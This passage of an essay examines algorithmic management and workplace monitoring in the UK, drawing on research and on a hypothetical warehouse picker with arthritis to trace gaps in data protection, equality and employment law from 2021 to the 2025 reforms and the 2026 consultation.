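There is less research on autonomy. Siegel and colleagues chose their four outcomes because too few studies had measured others, and they treated lost autonomy as one reason why monitoring might cause stress. *Algorithmic management and gig worker well-being* (2026) tested that idea more directly. It reports that gig workers under more algorithmic management had lower wellbeing, and that less autonomy and greater insecurity accounted for at least part of the link. The link was weaker among workers who thought unions were effective in improving their conditions, which fits the testimony that the worst abuses happened where unions had no access. However, gig workers were the group the APPG least needed to persuade anyone about, and a supermarket employee with a permanent contract may not share their insecurity.

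Some of the most detailed evidence on employees comes from Amazon's warehouses. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of following workers' online communities and interviews with 16 workers. The tracking system combined scanners, productivity rates and barcodes on products and workers' badges. Its records often differed from the work people had actually done, and someone then had to correct them. This supports the APPG's concern about automated assessment, because workers can't get a wrong record corrected if nobody listens to them.

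Workers also had "tricks" for dealing with the system, so they kept more control than the APPG's account suggests. Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the games the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw in a factory, where workers sped up their machines to beat their quotas. Winning relieved their boredom and increased the company's output. Workers who win these games may be helping to tighten their own targets, like the engineer who rushes to finish early.

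Cheon and Erickson conducted 16 interviews, too few to show how common any of this is, and they did not measure anyone's health. They also mention research in which women doing gig work felt safer because of algorithmic surveillance. The APPG relied on a journalist for its account of warehouse targets, and four years later Cheon and Erickson wrote that hearsay and journalism still overshadowed research on the effects of algorithmic management.

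## The gaps between data protection, equality and employment law

A worker who loses a job over an automated target needs some way to challenge the decision, even if monitoring has little effect on stress on average. The APPG on the Future of Work thought existing law often provided none, because the problems it had found "lie between data protection, labour and equality laws". This was mostly right in 2021, although disabled workers had better protection than most. Changes to the law since then have helped employees who lose their jobs more than those who are struggling to keep up with targets.

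### The lawyers behind the claim

The APPG relied on oral evidence from the barrister Helen Mountfield and on *Mind the Gap* (2020), by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). These amount to one source, because Mountfield chaired the Equality Task Force that produced *Mind the Gap*. IFOW set up the task force after news that employers were using facial analysis software in job interviews, according to its *Announcing the IFOW Equality Task Force*. The task force tested the law against case studies. According to IFOW's *An Accountability for Algorithms Act*, it found a "regulatory lacuna" in which no law held people properly to account for their choices in designing and using such software, and no single body oversaw its use at work. But the task force's main finding was about equality and data protection law, so it gives less support to the APPG's claim about employment law.

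*Technology Managing People*, which the TUC commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters, covers all three areas. Completed in February 2021, it reaches 15 conclusions about how far the law could control AI at work. The TUC wanted reform, and union officials, including two of the APPG's witnesses, helped with the work. Allen and Masters's analysis is still the more useful one, because they cite the statutes and cases they rely on and point out where the law works. They thought the existing laws were "by no means completely ineffective" but had many significant gaps.

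### A picker who misses the rate

Suppose a warehouse's software flags anyone who works below 80% of the shift's average speed, which it recalculates each month. A year ago the average was 280 items an hour, so the threshold was 224. Colleagues have since sped up, raising the average to 300 and the threshold to 240. A picker who has been an employee for 14 months has arthritis severe enough to count as a disability in law, and has worked at 230 items an hour throughout. The software recommends dismissing the picker, and a manager approves it.

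### Data protection law in 2021

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's data protection regulation, restricted significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The manager's approval could take this dismissal outside the article, even if the manager only glanced at the screen. Regulators said in guidance that token involvement did not count, but the article did not state this. The picker would also have had little idea what the manager had done.

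If Article 22 did apply, the employer could still use an exception for decisions necessary to a contract, if the picker could ask for a person to intervene and could contest the result. The picker would also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Allen and Masters found that a general description could satisfy this. They cited European guidance in which a lender explains a credit score by listing the main things it considered. An employer could similarly tell the picker that the software compares each person's speed with the shift average, without saying whose times were used or whether the software allowed for heavy items.

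The picker also had a right to a copy of their own data. This would have helped if a broken scanner had missed some items, because employers must keep personal data accurate. But the figure of 230 was correct, and the picker lost the job because the average rose. That average came from colleagues' data, which the picker had no right to see.

Employers also needed a lawful ground for collecting the data. Allen and Masters worried that employers could defend almost any monitoring as necessary for the employment contract or for their own legitimate interests, since there was little case law on either. Workers could object to processing based on legitimate interests but not to processing based on the contract.

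Employers had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting high-risk monitoring, but they did not have to publish it, and the APPG could only encourage them to do so. The group overstated the gap when it wrote that companies were "not required to produce any assessment" of how their systems could affect the workforce, because safety law also required risk assessments. Still, an employer could carefully complete a data protection assessment without considering whether someone with arthritis could meet a target of picking 240 items an hour.

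All of these rights were hard to enforce. Employment tribunals, which are relatively cheap and accessible, could not hear claims under the UK GDPR. The picker would have had to go to court or complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

### Equality law in 2021

The picker had a much better case under the Equality Act 2010, which protects workers from their first day. Section 19 prohibits indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. Allen and Masters argued that an algorithm, or even the data behind it, could be such a rule, though no British court had yet confirmed this. To justify the rate, the employer would have to show that it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which is rarely possible if a less discriminatory rule would achieve the same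 aim.

Section 20 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. A 75% threshold for this picker would have meant 225 items an hour, which the picker was already exceeding. If the employer knew about the arthritis, or ought to have known, it would struggle to explain why it had not tried that threshold. The picker could also argue under section 15 that the dismissal was unfavourable treatment arising from the disability.

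Mountfield told the APPG that "in general" the Act did not oblige employers or software designers to think about discrimination "as a proactive duty". The picker's case is a partial exception, because the duty to make adjustments applies before anybody sues. But if the same rate disadvantaged older workers or women returning from maternity leave, a private employer had no general duty to look for the problem. Public bodies had such a duty under the public sector equality duty, which the APPG wanted to extend to private firms.

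People can't bring a claim about a disadvantage they don't know about. Allen and Masters gave the example of an online advert for a science job that 20% more men than women saw because of how the software chose its audience. A woman who never saw the advert wouldn't know she had anything to complain about. The picker at least knows about the dismissal and the target, but not whether the software flagged disabled pickers more often than others. Under the 1989 European ruling in *Danfoss*, a tribunal could sometimes infer discrimination if an employer failed to explain an opaque system. That might help the picker in a hearing, but few people would start a case hoping for that inference.

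In December 2020, a court in Bologna applied ordinary discrimination law to an algorithm. It held that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was indirectly discriminatory because it treated late cancellations alike whether or not the rider had a good reason, such as illness or childcare. The case is good evidence that courts don't always need a special law on algorithms. But a trade union brought the case, and in Britain an individual worker would normally have to bring the claim.

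### Employment and safety law in 2021

Employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service, so the picker could not. People with the less protected legal status of "worker", including many in the gig economy, could not claim at all.

Allen and Masters thought unfair dismissal law worked well for those it covered. In one of their case studies, an absence system fails to register a doctor's note, and a manager relies on the system and dismisses the employee. A tribunal would probably find this unfair, because the absence was authorised. The picker would have had a harder case, even after two years' service, because the record was accurate. A tribunal asks whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed the employee, and that test leaves employers considerable freedom to set demanding targets.

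The employer also did not have to discuss the target with staff before introducing it. A union recognised by the employer could request information it needed for collective bargaining, but the law did not require the employer to bargain over software. Other duties to consult covered particular subjects, such as health and safety, or applied only if employees asked for a formal arrangement.

Health and safety law came closest to dealing with the pace of work itself. Employers had to assess risks to their staff and take reasonable steps to reduce them, and those risks could include strain from rising targets. But Allen and Masters knew of no case in which anyone had used this law to protect workers' mental health from new technology.

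### The harm that remains

A different worker's case supports the APPG's claim most clearly. Suppose a colleague with no disability can comfortably pick 235 items an hour but hurries all day to reach 240, skips breaks and goes home in pain. The employer holds accurate data on this worker and hasn't dismissed them. Equality law compares how a rule affects different groups, so it offers little against a rate that wears everyone down. Only safety law deals directly with the harm, and its use against such rates was largely untested.

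Individual rights are also poorly suited to challenging a target that depends on everyone's speed. If the picker wins a discrimination claim, the tribunal can award compensation, but the same rate will still apply to the other workers on the shift. The APPG therefore argued against relying on individual rights without also considering the effects on groups.

Enforcement was divided in the same way as the law. The Information Commissioner's Office dealt with data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission with discrimination, and the Health and Safety Executive or the local council with safety, while a dismissed employee had to go to a tribunal. A regulator could do its own job well without having any reason to ask how the 240 came about. The APPG's legal witnesses also described gaps in the regulators' powers and resources.

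### Guidance or a new law

Others thought the existing laws were adequate if employers understood them. In its 2020 review of bias in algorithms, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's advisory body on data and AI, called for government leadership, coordination and further guidance. IFOW's head and Robin Allen were two of the review's three independent advisers. IFOW's head supported the findings but wrote in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* that the review should have called for new legislation. In its 2023 white paper on AI, the government also favoured existing law, leaving regulators to apply shared principles that would not at first have statutory force.

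Allen and Masters give this view some support. They thought the right to privacy in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights was adequate for monitoring at work, and that employers mainly lacked binding guidance on how to apply it. Better guidance could also have settled what "necessary" monitoring means. But only legislation could have let the picker claim unfair dismissal after 14 months, take a data protection claim to a tribunal, or insist on consultation.

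To address software developers' worries about trade secrets and people gaming the software, the APPG had borrowed the idea of "layered" explanations, simpler for workers than for regulators, from guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute. Allen and Masters feared that trade agreements could get in the way. The UK's 2020 agreement with Japan stops either government from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale, but lets regulators and courts obtain it for an investigation or a case, which fits the layered approach. The picker could do without the code if told whose times went into the average, over what period, and whether the software adjusted for the items picked. Workers might use some of this information to favour easy items, but an employer could deal with that by giving difficult items more weight.

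### The same dismissal in December 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This helps the picker if the manager approved the dismissal without looking into the case. If the manager looked into it properly, the new articles don't apply, just as Article 22 would not have applied in 2021. The Information Commissioner's Office began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

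The Act also made it easier for employers to automate decisions by replacing Article 22's ban, which had exceptions, with rules that generally allow automated decisions with safeguards. The employer must tell the picker about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. The Act does not specify how detailed the information must be, though ministers can add requirements. The picker therefore has a clearer right to challenge an automated dismissal but less protection against being dismissed that way.

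Stricter rules apply if the decision uses health data or other sensitive data. The employer then needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Oddly, this means that software that records the picker's arthritis in order to apply a lower target may face stricter rules than software that records only scanning times. An employer can avoid this problem by having a manager make the decision properly, which would probably be better for the picker too.

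Other changes to data protection law matter less here. An employer answering a request for personal data need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists the section containing this rule as in force since 19 June 2025. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that the reforms also gave the Information Commissioner's Office wider enforcement powers and created a statutory complaints system from June 2026. Employers must still carry out an impact assessment for high-risk monitoring, but they still don't have to publish it.

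The Employment Rights Act 2025 will make a bigger difference. From 1 January 2027, employees will need six months' service instead of two years to claim unfair dismissal, according to *Unfair dismissal rights*, the government's guidance for business. Employees with six months' service will also be able to ask for written reasons for their dismissal, which would give the picker a simple way to find out how much the employer relied on the software.

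Whether the picker can claim depends on the date the job ends, as Henderson points out in *Timing for unfair dismissal reforms confirmed*. If the employer gives a week's notice on 14 December 2026, the job ends on 21 December and the picker can't claim, but if it gives the same notice on 28 December, the job ends on 4 January 2027 and the picker can.

The Act also removes the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal, which is currently the lower of a year's pay and £123,543 (Faegre Drinker, *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026). For a picker who earns £26,000 a year, this will matter only if the dismissal costs them more than that. Workers who are not employees will still have no claim.

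The picker's strongest case is therefore still a disability discrimination claim, as it was in 2021, and the new Act does not change that claim. The colleague who hurries to reach 240 gains almost nothing from either Act.

### The government's consultation on monitoring

Ministers now accept part of the APPG's diagnosis. In September 2025 Lord Leong, answering for the government, said monitoring could put workers at risk if employers used it without considering "data protection, equality and employment rights" (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2025). The APPG named the same three areas of law.

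The UK government's consultation on workplace monitoring, *Make Work Pay* (2026), ran from 8 July to 30 September. Like the APPG's term "algorithmic systems", it covers systems with and without AI. The government calls existing law "a strong foundation" but accepts that employers do not always understand or apply it consistently. The Information Commissioner's Office had published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023, so guidance alone does not seem to have solved the problem.

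The consultation puts forward a statutory code of practice, a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives, and non-statutory guidance. The government has no settled preference and says it may do nothing. One of the consultation's suggestions for good practice is that employers check whether performance scores disadvantage disabled workers and make adjustments, which the picker needed.

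A code would have limited force because breaking it would not give anyone a new legal claim. But if a worker won an existing claim and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, a tribunal could raise the compensation by up to 25%. If the picker won £8,000 for discrimination, the tribunal might add up to £2,000. The colleague who had not lost a job or suffered discrimination would probably get nothing.

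A duty to consult could help both, because staff could question the target before the employer introduced it. But the employer would not need their agreement, and the penalty for failing to consult might be a payment that left the software in place. The UK government also points out that employers often introduce monitoring gradually, which makes it hard to say when they should consult. The picker's threshold rose from 224 to 240 because colleagues worked faster, without any new software or decision by a manager. A duty that applied only when an employer introduced or changed a system could miss that increase.
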